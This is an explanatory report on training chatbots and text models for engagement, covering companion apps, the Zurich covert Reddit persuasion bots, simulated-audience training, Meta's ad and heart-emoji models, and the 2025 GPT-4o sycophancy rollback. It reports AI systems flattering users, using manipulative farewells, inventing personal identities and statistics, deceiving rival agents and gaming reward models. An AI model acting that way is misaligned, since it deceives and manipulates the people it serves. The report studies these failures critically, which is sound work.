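Chai is the only one of the six companies with a published experiment on training for continued conversation, yet it had the lowest rate of manipulative farewells among the five ordinary companion apps. That does not fit well with the simple explanation that training for engagement leads to such farewells. But the experiment dates from 2022 and 2023 and the audit from 2025, so Chai may have changed its methods in between. The other companies may also have trained on engagement just as heavily without publishing anything. Flourish shows that a companion app can do without manipulative farewells, but one app with a different purpose is not enough to identify which design choice made the difference.

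A direct test would be to train copies of one chatbot on different signals and compare how they respond when users say goodbye. In 2023, Chai had everything it needed to do this, including three reward models with different targets and thousands of users for each.

### Companions and loneliness

Some people form strong attachments to these personas. In an earlier study by De Freitas, about half of Replika users were in a romantic relationship with their companion, according to Harvard Gazette. Companies can reasonably say that these users get something they value, and De Freitas and his colleagues have found that companions can relieve loneliness.

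StateScoop, a news site on state government, describes MIT Media Lab research in which people who used chatbots more each day were also lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and more likely to use it in ways resembling addiction. This correlation may arise because lonely people turn to chatbots more, because heavy use leaves less time for friends, or both.

The two findings can both be true. A conversation may make someone feel better for an evening without addressing why they were lonely, and they may come back the next night for the same relief, which an operator would record as excellent retention. For social media feeds, return visits seemed a better guide to value than the length of a visit, and Chai's results are a reason to distrust length for companions too. But an operator can't use retention alone to distinguish a companion that helps people from one they have come to depend on.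 The operator would also have to follow how users are doing outside the app, including users who have stopped using it.

### Rules on engagement design

The first American rules on companion chatbots, from 2025, dealt mainly with suicide risk and with disclosing that the chatbot is not human. New York State Senate material on that year's budget describes a requirement to remind users of this at least once a day and in any conversation of more than three hours. California's law, which the California Governor's Office (2025) announced that October, requires platforms to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. It also requires regular break reminders for minors, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026).

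Such reminders probably do little to counter manipulative farewells. The people who talked to Jessie knew it was an AI, and the tactics still worked on them. An analysis for the California Legislature had already warned that attempts to draw lonely users back in could amount to emotional manipulation and deepen their dependence.

The laws of 2026 come closer to regulating engagement itself, but mostly for children. In September, California's governor signed a law that limits how long minors may talk to chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that the law is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after exchanges with ChatGPT, and that OpenAI supported it. Like Microsoft's 30-minute limit for XiaoIce,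 a time limit works regardless of what the chatbot has learned to say. A separate law, signed the same day, requires social media companies to either remove features such as infinite scroll and autoplay for users under 16 or bar those users.

New York's law, signed in October 2026 and in force from January 1, 2027, bans twelve kinds of unsafe chatbot feature for minors. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) includes flattery and sycophancy, emotional appeals, and outputs that put engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails. It also forbids a chatbot from using personal information learned in an earlier session, which would make it hard to sustain the long relationships XiaoIce's designers wanted. The ban covers most general chatbots as well as companions. Operators must check that a user is an adult before offering the listed features, so the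 ban also protects adults whose age hasn't been checked. Fines can reach $25,000 per violation.

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, says in LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins. "Please don't leave, I need you!" is plainly an emotional appeal, but a company could argue that "Before you go, I want to say one more thing," which kept people far longer, is just conversation.

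New York's list also concerns what a chatbot produces, so companies can still train on continued conversation if the results follow the rules. A company could filter out phrases regulators recognize but keep the same training target, and the reward model would then favor whatever else kept people talking. California's law offers another way to catch this because it bars emotionally manipulative behavior and, as LaCasse reports, requires safety assessments, testing and independent audits. Auditors could ask which signal the company trains on and what happens when users say goodbye. Twelve states had passed some kind of chatbot safety law by July 2026, but aside from following age limits and reminder rules, companies may still be free to tune an adult's companion to make leaving difficult.

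## The Reddit bots of the University of Zurich experiment

Chai inferred what people thought of a reply from whether they kept typing, whereas people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit debate forum with about 3.8 million members, say outright when a reply has persuaded them. They post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" (Δ) to a comment that makes them reconsider. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts there to see how many deltas they could win. Some replies came from a model the researchers had tuned on delta-winning comments, and these did worse than replies from untuned models.

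### What a delta records

A delta is closer to a considered judgment than a like is, because the poster has read an argument against their own view and publicly admits it had some force. In an example from *Can AI Change Your View?*, the Zurich team's anonymous draft, a member who wants higher pay for some teachers awards a delta to a comment that raised "factors that I previously ignored". Deltas are also scarce. *ARGUS* (2026), a study of storytelling in arguments, counts 11,643 in threads from January 2013 to August 2015, an average of 0.57 per thread.

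A poster can award a delta for a full reversal, a revised opinion, or a concession, which *Change My View?* (2026) treats as separate categories. In a concession, the poster grants a good point but keeps their view. A delta doesn't show that a change of view lasted. Members also come to the forum to hear counterarguments, so a comment that wins deltas there might not sway people who didn't ask to hear any.

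Posters can judge an argument by thinking about it, but they usually have to take a commenter's personal story on trust. A commenter can therefore earn a delta with an invented experience as easily as with a real one.

### How the system chose a reply

The system first filtered out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023. It then assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions, which it balanced by topic and reading difficulty:

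- In the generic condition, the models saw only the post.
- In the personalized condition, another model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. The models writing the replies could use these guesses.
- In the community-aligned condition, the replies came from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned on comments that won deltas before the experiment.

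For each post, the system generated 16 candidate replies. A language model then picked a winner by comparing them in pairs in a knockout tournament. This is best-of-n selection with a model in place of the real audience. Some of the training experiments in the next section also use simulated audiences. A researcher reviewed the winning reply and posted it from an invented account after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes.

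Deltas affected the replies only through the examples used to fine-tune the community-aligned model. The draft doesn't mention any step where newly won deltas changed later replies, so the experiment tests a single round of tuning on approval.

### The results, and the posts that disappeared

The table gives the share of comments that won a delta.

| Condition | Share with a delta | 95% interval | Models writing the replies |
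|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 18.0% | 13–25% | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B |
| Community-aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
| Human commenters | 2.7% | 2–3% | None |

The personalized replies had a higher success rate than 99% of members who had posted at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment. But profiling the posters, the most intrusive part of the experiment, brought no clear benefit. The personalized replies succeeded only 1.2 percentage points more often than the generic ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

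These rates cover only 478 of the 1,061 posts the accounts commented on, because the researchers discarded 583 that had been deleted. This could bias the results if deletion depended on how the argument went. For example, a poster tired of being contradicted might delete the thread instead of awarding a delta. If none of the deleted posts would have produced a delta, and each condition lost the same share of posts, the AI rates would fall to about 8%, 8% and 4%. The human rate might fall too, but the draft doesn't say how the researchers treated deleted posts in the baseline.

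The researchers later told forum members that their accounts had earned 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* (2025). That is 7.7%, less than half the rate for generic or personalized replies. The 1,783 comments may include some on deleted posts and some from accounts that Reddit had hidden from other users.

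The comparison with humans has other problems. The baseline averages everyone who replied directly to a post, including people who wrote only a sentence, while the AI accounts posted the best of 16 attempts. The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) points out that some of the human commenters may also have used AI. On the other hand, the researchers credited a human comment with any delta in the conversation that followed it, and report that the results held when they adjusted for how quickly each comment appeared.

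*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) later supported the broad claim that AI can out-argue people. But an AI that is good at debate may still have little influence when it works covertly on people who haven't asked for a debate. In the field experiment *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), covert persuasion moved people's views on universal basic income by only 0.034 standard deviations toward the side the AI argued for, with a plausible range from zero to 0.069.

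### Why tuning on deltas may have hurt

The model tuned on deltas earned them three times as often as human commenters did, but only about half as often as the untuned models. Doublespeed promises advertisers that it will use their best-performing content as training data, and this result suggests that such training can make a good model worse.

The 7.8-point gap between the generic and community-aligned replies could be due to chance, but that is unlikely. If the 478 posts were divided evenly, each condition had about 159, and the gap has a standard error of about 3.7 points. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from half a point to 15 points.

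Another explanation is that fine-tuning teaches a model to write typical winning comments, which may not be very good. Suppose 10% of human comments are strong and win a delta 10% of the time, while the rest are ordinary and win 2% of the time. Out of 1,000 comments, the 100 strong ones win 10 deltas and the 900 ordinary ones win 18, for an overall rate of 2.8%, close to the forum's real one. Only 10 of the 28 winning comments, or 36%, are strong. A model that imitated the winning comments perfectly would write strong comments 36% of the time and win about 5% of the time. That is better than the average human, but this fine-tuning would worsen a model that already wrote only strong comments and won 10% of the time.

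A winning comment may also depend on the conversation around it. *Characteristics of persuasive deltaboard members on Reddit’s r/ChangeMyView* found that the forum's top persuaders cited more outside evidence, wrote longer comments and argued back and forth more than equally active members. Posters can award a delta deep in such an exchange. If the training examples included these later comments, the model may have learned to write good follow-ups rather than the opening replies it was meant to write.

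The conditions also used different models. Three companies' models wrote the generic and personalized replies, while the community-aligned replies all came from GPT-4o. Claude or Llama may have been better at this task, or the judge may have benefited from a more varied set of candidates. The forum's moderators objected that mixing models made the findings hard to interpret. The researchers could have separated the effect of tuning from the choice of model by adding a condition with only untuned GPT-4o.

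Outsiders can't settle the question from the comments. After the experiment became public, Reddit let the moderators release an archive of the comments. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analyzed it in *How Far Did They Go?*, but they couldn't compare the tuned replies with the others because the archive doesn't record which condition or model produced each comment.

### Invented lives

The accounts often cited invented personal experiences, which lent their arguments authority. The forum's moderators listed accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor specializing in abuse and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (CMV Mod Team, 2025). Another account claimed to have been a surrogate mother while arguing against a ban on paid surrogacy, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped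 study after backlash*.

Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to classify 1,532 of the comments. It labeled 42.9% as making a first-person claim to an identity, such as a profession, an ethnicity or being a survivor. It labeled 64.7% as appealing to personal experience and 3.9% as citing formal credentials. The study's higher figure of 67.2% for any use of identity overstates how often the accounts invented one, because it includes comments that refer to other people's identities, such as one that mentions teenagers.

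Human members seem to claim authority less often than the AI did. Nearly all of the AI comments made such a claim, while earlier studies cited by Jaidka and Ahmed found that most human counterarguments on the forum made none. However, those studies looked at different threads, and the topics may have differed.

The researchers had given the models permission to invent people, so the models did not have to learn this from the deltas. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, a blog post about the moderators' announcement, quotes a planned prompt that forbade lying about facts and real events but added that "you are allowed to make up a persona". The tournament may have made invented experiences more common, if the judge found them persuasive. Checking this would require comparing the winning reply to each post with the 15 rejected candidates, but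 the archive contains only what the accounts posted.

The forum's reaction leaves little doubt that the audience, on reflection, did not endorse the fake identities. The definition of drift also requires that users rewarded them with deltas, which is less clear. Jaidka and Ahmed did not test whether comments with an invented identity won more deltas than those without. If such comments did win more, part of the AI's advantage over humans would come from being allowed to lie. Willison applies this point to the whole comparison, saying that debaters who can fabricate personal stories might beat those who stick to the truth, whether they are people or machines.

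Human review did not stop any of this. The researchers said they checked every comment for harm and that none advocated harmful positions, although The Decoder reports that one account argued for killing people born with severe disabilities. A reviewer looking for abuse or dangerous advice could also easily approve a calm, sympathetic story from a bot posing as an assault survivor, because the story's main fault is that it is false, which the instructions allowed.

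### The dispute over consent

The researchers contacted the moderators in March 2025, and the moderators told the forum on April 26. The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025) quotes replies in which the researchers argued that experiments with consent can't show how people behave when they don't know someone is trying to persuade them, which is the situation malicious actors would exploit. They also called their 10 to 15 posts a day negligible on a forum that gets about 7,000.

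The moderators replied that the forum bans undisclosed AI, that they would have refused permission, and that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. The offline method is limited because the author of an archived post can't award a delta to a new comment. But the need for secrecy doesn't explain the invented identities, since an account can hide that it is an AI without claiming to be a rape survivor.

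The researchers could have told the moderators about the experiment while keeping it secret from posters. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst compares the forum to a school, where researchers need the administration's permission before they begin. She accepts that researchers sometimes can't ask participants for consent in advance, but says they must then inform participants afterwards and let them withdraw their data. She thinks the study probably wouldn't have counted as low-risk because of the trauma therapist persona.

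The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The moderators say the researchers later switched from the "values based arguments" the committee had authorized to personalized and fine-tuned ones without consulting it again. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that, in the prompt for profiling posters, the researchers falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent, and added that it needn't worry about ethics or privacy.

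The draft claims that forum members never raised concerns that AI had written the comments, and warns that bots could blend into online communities. But some people may have kept their suspicions to themselves during the experiment because they worried that posting them would break one of the forum's rules. The moderators expected members to have this worry about discussing fake AI accounts under the announcement, and assured them that the rule did not prevent it there. Reddit's automated filters hid 21 of the 34 accounts within two weeks. The company told Research Live (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*) that it had identified most of the accounts before the researchers came forward.

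The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, saying the risks were minimal and the insights important. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", banned the accounts and announced legal demands. Within days the researchers decided not to publish. They also apologized and said they had permanently stopped using the data. The forum may have suffered more lasting harm. Sara Gilbert, a Cornell researcher quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't.

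Anyone can still train a model on deltas, the marks that show which comments changed a poster's mind. *Change My View?* uses a public collection of 293,297 comments from the forum that includes these marks. By contrast, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* released only 24 example conversations, under a UK AI Security Institute policy that protects personal data. The policy also reflects a concern that developers could use transcripts labelled with their persuasive effect to train more persuasive models.

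## Language models trained on audience choices and ad clicks

The Zurich researchers let their Reddit accounts invent people, so their experiment can't show whether training on an audience's approval makes a model less honest. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied this question with models they had told to stick to the facts. They trained the models on a simulated audience's choices and compared how often the models wrote something false or harmful before and after training. Meta and Baidu have trained models on real people's clicks.

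### Training on simulated readers

The experiment used two open models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches based on Amazon's descriptions of electronics, campaign statements based on the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts based on news articles. For each task, El and Zou used 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing.

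The model wrote two versions for each source text, and 20 simulated readers commented on both and chose one. Each reader was OpenAI's GPT-4o mini playing a character described in a short biography. The paper's two example characters are Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*.

In the simpler training method, rejection fine-tuning, the researchers kept the version that most readers chose and fine-tuned the model to make such versions more likely. Let a be the source text, m* the winning version (including the model's reasoning before it), and π(m* | a) the probability that the model writes m* when given a. Training minimizes

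L₁ = −average of log π(m* | a)

This loss is small when the model gives the winning versions a high probability. The losing versions don't appear in it.

The other method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what the readers said. If tᵢ is the comment of reader i, and m₁ and m₂ are the two versions, training minimizes

L₂ = L₁ − λ × average of [log π(t₁ | a, m₁, m₂) + … + log π(t₂₀ | a, m₁, m₂)]

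The number λ, which El and Zou set to 1, controls how much the comments count. A comment might show which sentence led someone to choose one pitch over the other, which the choice alone doesn't show.

Choosing the better of two versions is mild selection. If readers rank versions consistently, any of three versions by the same model is equally likely to be the best, so the better of two beats the remaining one two thirds of the time. A model that imitated the winners perfectly would therefore win about 67% of comparisons with the original model. The training took one or two hours on a single graphics processor, so an operator of synthetic personas could easily do the same.

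### Win rates and harmful statements

The trained models won more often than the untrained ones on every task, though Qwen barely improved at sales. The table shows how many percentage points each win rate was above 50%, the rate for two equally appealing models.

| Task | Qwen, trained on winners | Qwen, winners and comments | Llama, trained on winners | Llama, winners and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
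| Sales | +0.08 | +0.52 | +6.26 | +5.93 |
| Elections | +2.41 | +3.04 | +4.16 | +4.87 |
| Social media | +5.44 | +7.51 | +2.82 | +2.43 |

El and Zou used another language model, GPT-4o, to check every text for harm. It counted unfair or deceptive selling as misrepresentation, and charged phrases such as "take back" as populism. It counted any number or statistic that was not in the source as disinformation, and promoting or glamorizing dangerous or illegal acts as unsafe encouragement. The next table gives the share of texts it flagged, with the relative change in brackets.

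| Measure | Model | Untrained | Trained on winners | Winners and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation, sales | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57.1%) | 1.27% (+39.6%) |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+5.7%) | 2.60% (+14.0%) |
| Populism, elections | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% (+12.5%) | 29.87% (+11.9%) |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% (+6.2%) | 24.97% (+8.5%) |
| Disinformation, elections | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22.3%) | 7.23% (+26.8%) |
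| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26.2%) | 6.41% (+26.2%) |
| Unsafe encouragement, social media | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% (+5.6%) | 1.86% (+16.3%) |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% (+26.5%) | 1.37% (+39.8%) |
| Disinformation, social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139.2%) | 4.79% (+188.6%) |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (−14.7%) | 5.53% (−28.9%) |

The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts. After training on winners and comments, Qwen won 57.5% of comparisons, and its rate of disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79% (from about 17 to 49 of 1,024 posts). Llama's posts on the same task also became more popular, but its rate of disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, so the simulated readers did not always reward invented numbers.

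Some of the errors may come from writing in more detail. In one example, the untrained model's post about a bombing in Pakistan gave no death toll. The model trained on winners correctly wrote that at least 78 people had died, while the one also trained on comments wrote 80. In another, the untrained model left out what a watch case was made of, while the model trained on comments described it as silicone, which was not in the product description. If readers like specific details, a model will supply more of them, including some it has no basis for.

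### How strong the evidence is

El and Zou write that harm increased in nine out of ten cases. The ten cases are five measures of harm for each of two models, and the exception is Llama's disinformation on social media. Since they trained each model in two ways, the table contains 20 comparisons, 18 of which show an increase. The comparisons are not independent, because both trained versions of a model are compared with the same untrained texts. If those texts happened to contain few errors, both versions would look worse.

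The abstract also combines results from different models. It reports a 4.9% gain in vote share accompanied by 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. The gain came from Llama trained on winners and comments, but both increases in harm came from Qwen trained on winners alone, which gained only 2.4 points. For sales, the abstract pairs the 6.3% gain from Llama trained on winners alone with the 14.0% rise in misrepresentation from Llama trained on winners and comments. Misrepresentation rose only 5.7% in the model trained on winners alone. The social media figures all come from a single model. El and Zou's abstract in the 2026 program of ICML, a machine learning conference, repeats all these figures.

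Many of the increases are small enough to be chance. Qwen's 57.1% rise in misrepresentation amounts to about 15 flagged pitches instead of 9. If we treat the texts as independent, the difference is 0.52 percentage points with a standard error of about 0.48. Qwen's win rate in sales also barely changed, so the rise in misrepresentation came with no real gain. By the same calculation, only Qwen's two increases in disinformation on social media are more than two standard errors above zero. Comparing texts about the same source might be more precise. The paper's margins of error don't show whether the increases are chance, because they come from running the detector three times on the same texts, not from training the models again.

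El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The gains in win rate were mostly larger this time, but harm rose in only 13 of 20 comparisons. On average, misrepresentation rose by 18% and populism by 19%, election disinformation did not change, and unsafe encouragement fell by 6%.

This second experiment also shows how much the relative increases depend on the untrained model's score. Qwen trained on winners and comments had a disinformation rate of 4.79% on social media with both audiences. But the untrained Qwen scored 1.66% in one set of tests and 2.70% in the other, so the same final rate is a rise of either 189% or 77%. The untrained model had not learned from either audience, so the difference must have another cause, such as random variation in what it wrote. A reader commenting on Language Log's *"Moloch's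 bargain"?* had already complained about the "spurious precision" of the 188.6% figure.

The detector is another source of uncertainty. People checked 20 examples for each measure and mostly agreed with the detector, but it missed four of the ten posts they considered unsafe encouragement. It also defines disinformation narrowly, counting a death toll changed from 78 to 80 but not a false statement without a number.

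The experiment also lacks a comparison with models fine-tuned on randomly chosen versions, which would separate the effect of the readers' choices from that of fine-tuning itself. Such a comparison mattered in *The Moltbook Files* (2026), where fine-tuning on posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, made models less truthful, but fine-tuning on the same amount of Reddit text did so to a similar extent. El and Zou's models learned from their own writing, which should change them less than Reddit posts would, but this would need to be tested.

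### What the human check covered

El and Zou also tested one trained model on people. They used 49 pairs of sales pitches, each with one pitch by the untrained Llama and one by Llama trained on winners and comments, and asked which would make people more likely to buy the product. The 38 people who passed the attention checks chose the trained model's pitch 520 times out of 925, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% from the simulated readers.

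The reported odds of getting this result by chance are well below 1 in 1,000, but the calculation treats the 925 answers as independent. The answers cover only 49 pairs of pitches, and when one pitch is clearly better, most people will choose it. If answers about the same pair had a correlation of 0.2, the result would be about 1.8 standard errors from an even split instead of the reported 3.8.

The test also can't show that people reward deception, because at Llama's measured rate of misrepresentation, only about one of the 49 trained pitches would be deceptive. People may have preferred the others for being clearer or livelier. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could use outside knowledge and penalize fabrications, which might reduce the harm.

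### Deception among competing models

Research from 2026 has tested related claims without repeating this experiment. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), language models ran competing businesses and emailed each other. A classifier judged 12.6% of 2,583 emails to be misaligned, mostly for false claims that the models could have checked. Nobody had trained these models on an audience's choices or prompted them to deceive. Misalignment was more common when a business was low on stock, but it did not rise or fall with model capability. Competitive situations can therefore bring out deception in models without further training.

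*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) trained models with a reward for either business success or honesty. After 50 steps of reinforcement learning, the rate of deception had risen by 2 percentage points under the business reward and fallen by 2 under the honesty reward, but neither change was statistically clear. Longer training might have had a larger effect. So far, there is only limited evidence that rewarding success reliably makes models more deceptive.

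### Whether simulated readers choose like real ones

Simulated readers are a cheap source of reward and can give any number of opinions, but a model trained on their choices learns what another language model predicts people will like. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) compares such predictions with real clicks from an archive of experiments run between 2013 and 2015. In these experiments, the news site Upworthy showed randomly chosen readers different headlines for the same article.

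The researchers showed the pretrained Qwen3-8B 2,892 pairs of headlines with clearly different click rates and asked which one it would click. It picked the real winner 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance. After fine-tuning on clicks from earlier experiments, it was right 86.5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, reached 72.1% without fine-tuning, slightly less than a simple classifier trained on the clicks.

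The untuned Qwen also made systematic errors, such as favoring headlines phrased as questions, which got fewer clicks. A writer trained on its choices would therefore write more question headlines and lose readers, which would help neither the operator nor the audience.

El and Zou's simulated shoppers did match real people in preferring the trained model's pitches overall. Accuracy may depend on the task and the model. Jung and An cite a review of more than 100 simulation studies, which found that simulations often get the direction of an effect right but are much less reliable about its size.

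### Meta's ad-writing model

Meta has enough real clicks that it doesn't need simulated readers. Its advertising tool suggests variations on an ad that a person has written, and the advertiser can run up to five versions. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, the model behind this tool, which was trained on how earlier ads had performed. AdLlama is based on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat.

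Advertisers had long tested several texts with the same picture and target audience. From these tests, the researchers built about 7 million pairs of ads that differed only in their text and marked the one with the higher click rate as the winner. They then trained a reward model to give each text a score r, so that the probability of the first text beating the second is

1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Equal scores mean that each option in a pair has a predicted 50% chance of winning, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring option's chance to about 73%. The finished reward model picked the winner in new pairs about 57% of the time.

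The researchers then used reinforcement learning to make AdLlama write texts that maximize

score − β × (distance from the original model) − α × (length)

The "distance" measures how far the probabilities of AdLlama's outputs have moved from those of the model before this training. The length penalty was needed because the model tended to write ads that were too long. Even with both penalties, the text eventually became repetitive or irrelevant while the score kept rising, much as in Gao and colleagues' experiments with reward models. Jiang and colleagues checked for this with a separate reward model and a small number of human ratings, and chose a version of AdLlama from before the decline.

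A ten-week test on Facebook in early 2024 randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to AdLlama or to a model that had only learned to imitate good ads. The test covered about 640,000 ad variations. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click rate, roughly 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The standard error implies a plausible range of about 1% to 13% for the relative increase.

Some of the gain may come from the number of ad variations rather than better wording. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more variations, about 19.9 each instead of 16.8, although they didn't create more ads. Facebook's delivery system favors the variations that perform best, so giving it more to choose from could raise the click rate even if the average text were no better.

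Jiang and colleagues report clicks, views, and the numbers of ads and variations, but they did not measure the ads' accuracy. Advertisers had to select each variation before it ran. An advertiser who knows the product can reject a false claim, but may let an exaggeration pass if it brings in profitable clicks. Meta's test gives good evidence that training on clicks works on a real audience. El and Zou's test used a mostly simulated audience, so its evidence about honesty is weaker. To measure any loss of accuracy that came with the extra clicks, Meta could ask people who know the products to check a sample of both models' ads.

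Jiang and colleagues would have preferred to train on purchases, but these are too rare to give a reliable signal, so they used clicks as a proxy. They trained AdLlama only once, on past ads, and suggest feeding the results of its own ads back into training, which would let it discover new tactics.

### Clickbait and heart emojis

*Why it Works* (Wang, Sudhir and Zhou, 2025) examined the headlines that models write after training on the Upworthy data. Its standard method was direct preference optimization, which skips the reward model and makes the winning headline in each pair more likely relative to the losing one. The abstract of a talk on this work, *From What Works to Why It Works*, reports that the share of generated headlines containing "shocking" rose from 0.7% to 43.7%. *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait* (Sudhir, 2026) reports that clickbait phrases in general became 10 to 25 times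 as common.

A word that wins many separate comparisons may not work well when nearly half of all headlines use it. The Upworthy tests compared individual headlines for an article, so they can't show how readers would respond to a whole page of "shocking" headlines.

To reduce the clickbait, the researchers had a language model propose reasons why some headlines did better, such as leaving readers curious or focusing on a person. They kept the reasons that improved the generated headlines and included them in fine-tuning. Human raters preferred these headlines 38% of the time and those from standard fine-tuning 31.5% of the time. The new method also reduced exaggeration without penalizing it directly. These were raters' opinions, and the new headlines might not win more clicks.

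Meta has tried a similar approach with a chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which Meta AI replies would receive a heart emoji from the user. They combined its score with scores for helpfulness and safety, and tested two versions of the chatbot on real users, with at least a million prompts for each. Compared with a model trained without the heart score, the version that gave hearts a small weight received 9.7% more of them, and the version that gave them a larger weight received 28% more. Hearts are rare, so the 28% gain meant about 128 hearts per 100,000 replies instead of 100.

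The average helpfulness score fell by 4% in the first version and 16% in the second. Both versions became more cheerful, and the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% in the first and 2.8% in the second. Users often give a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation, and replies with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one, so the model learned to say goodbye without waiting for the conversation to end. The second version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who had not tried to leave.

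Chai's labels had the opposite bias because they counted the last reply in a conversation as a failure. Neither signal measures whether the user is ready to leave.

The heart model was also poor at telling factual replies from false ones, so its scores did little to reward accuracy. It sometimes penalized appropriate refusals too, because users rarely give hearts to a chatbot that refuses their requests. Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety score to counteract this, but safety still declined somewhat.

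### Adding accuracy to the reward

A company can include accuracy in the reward instead of hoping that the audience will demand it. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Generate to Explore, Select to Exploit*, did this for a news feed at the Chinese company Baidu with more than 100 million daily users. Their system writes several headlines for each item and learns which to show each user. During training, each headline receives a score:

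score = predicted clicks + λ₁ × length score + λ₂ × faithfulness + λ₃ × novelty

A reward model trained on 8 million pairs predicts clicks. A separate model judges faithfulness, and headlines that are unsafe or factually inconsistent with the item get a penalty. In live tests, the system increased clicks by 2.57% and reading time by 0.87%.

The researchers call faithfulness a "hard constraint", but the formula adds it to the other terms. A false headline could still score highest if its predicted clicks outweighed the penalty. The protection therefore depends on the size of λ₂ and on how well the judge detects errors. The novelty term also rewards headlines for differing from the editor's original, which may lead to more mistakes. Rejecting every headline that fails the check would be stricter, but it would still let through errors the judge doesn't detect.

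Model providers can also restrict what customers train models to do. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI blocked the election task but allowed the sales and social media tasks.

Audiences could provide some protection if they could punish dishonesty. El and Zou's simulated readers saw only the two competing messages, so they had nothing to check a claim against. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), language models playing merchants also invented product features to beat their competitors, and instructions to be honest did not reliably stop them. The researchers then added a reputation penalty based on customer complaints, which reduced dishonest merchants' sales. The penalty ignored small numbers of complaints so that honest merchants would not suffer for an occasional unfair one. The merchants became more honest when they experienced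 the penalty, but not when their instructions merely described it.

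## Two chatbot failures of 2025: GPT-4o and Grok

When Meta rewarded its chatbot for heart emojis, a trial revealed the chatbot's unwanted goodbyes. In April 2025, OpenAI began rewarding ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, for thumbs-up clicks. It acted on the resulting flattery only after releasing the new version. In July, the chatbot Grok praised Hitler in public replies on X. Its developer, xAI, blamed a few lines of instructions, not training.

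### The April update to GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. For the April update, OpenAI's engineers made many versions, kept a handful that scored well on intelligence and safety, and tried these on some users in A/B tests. Users preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

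OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users complained right away that ChatGPT was telling them they were geniuses. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives with every conversation. On Monday it started restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

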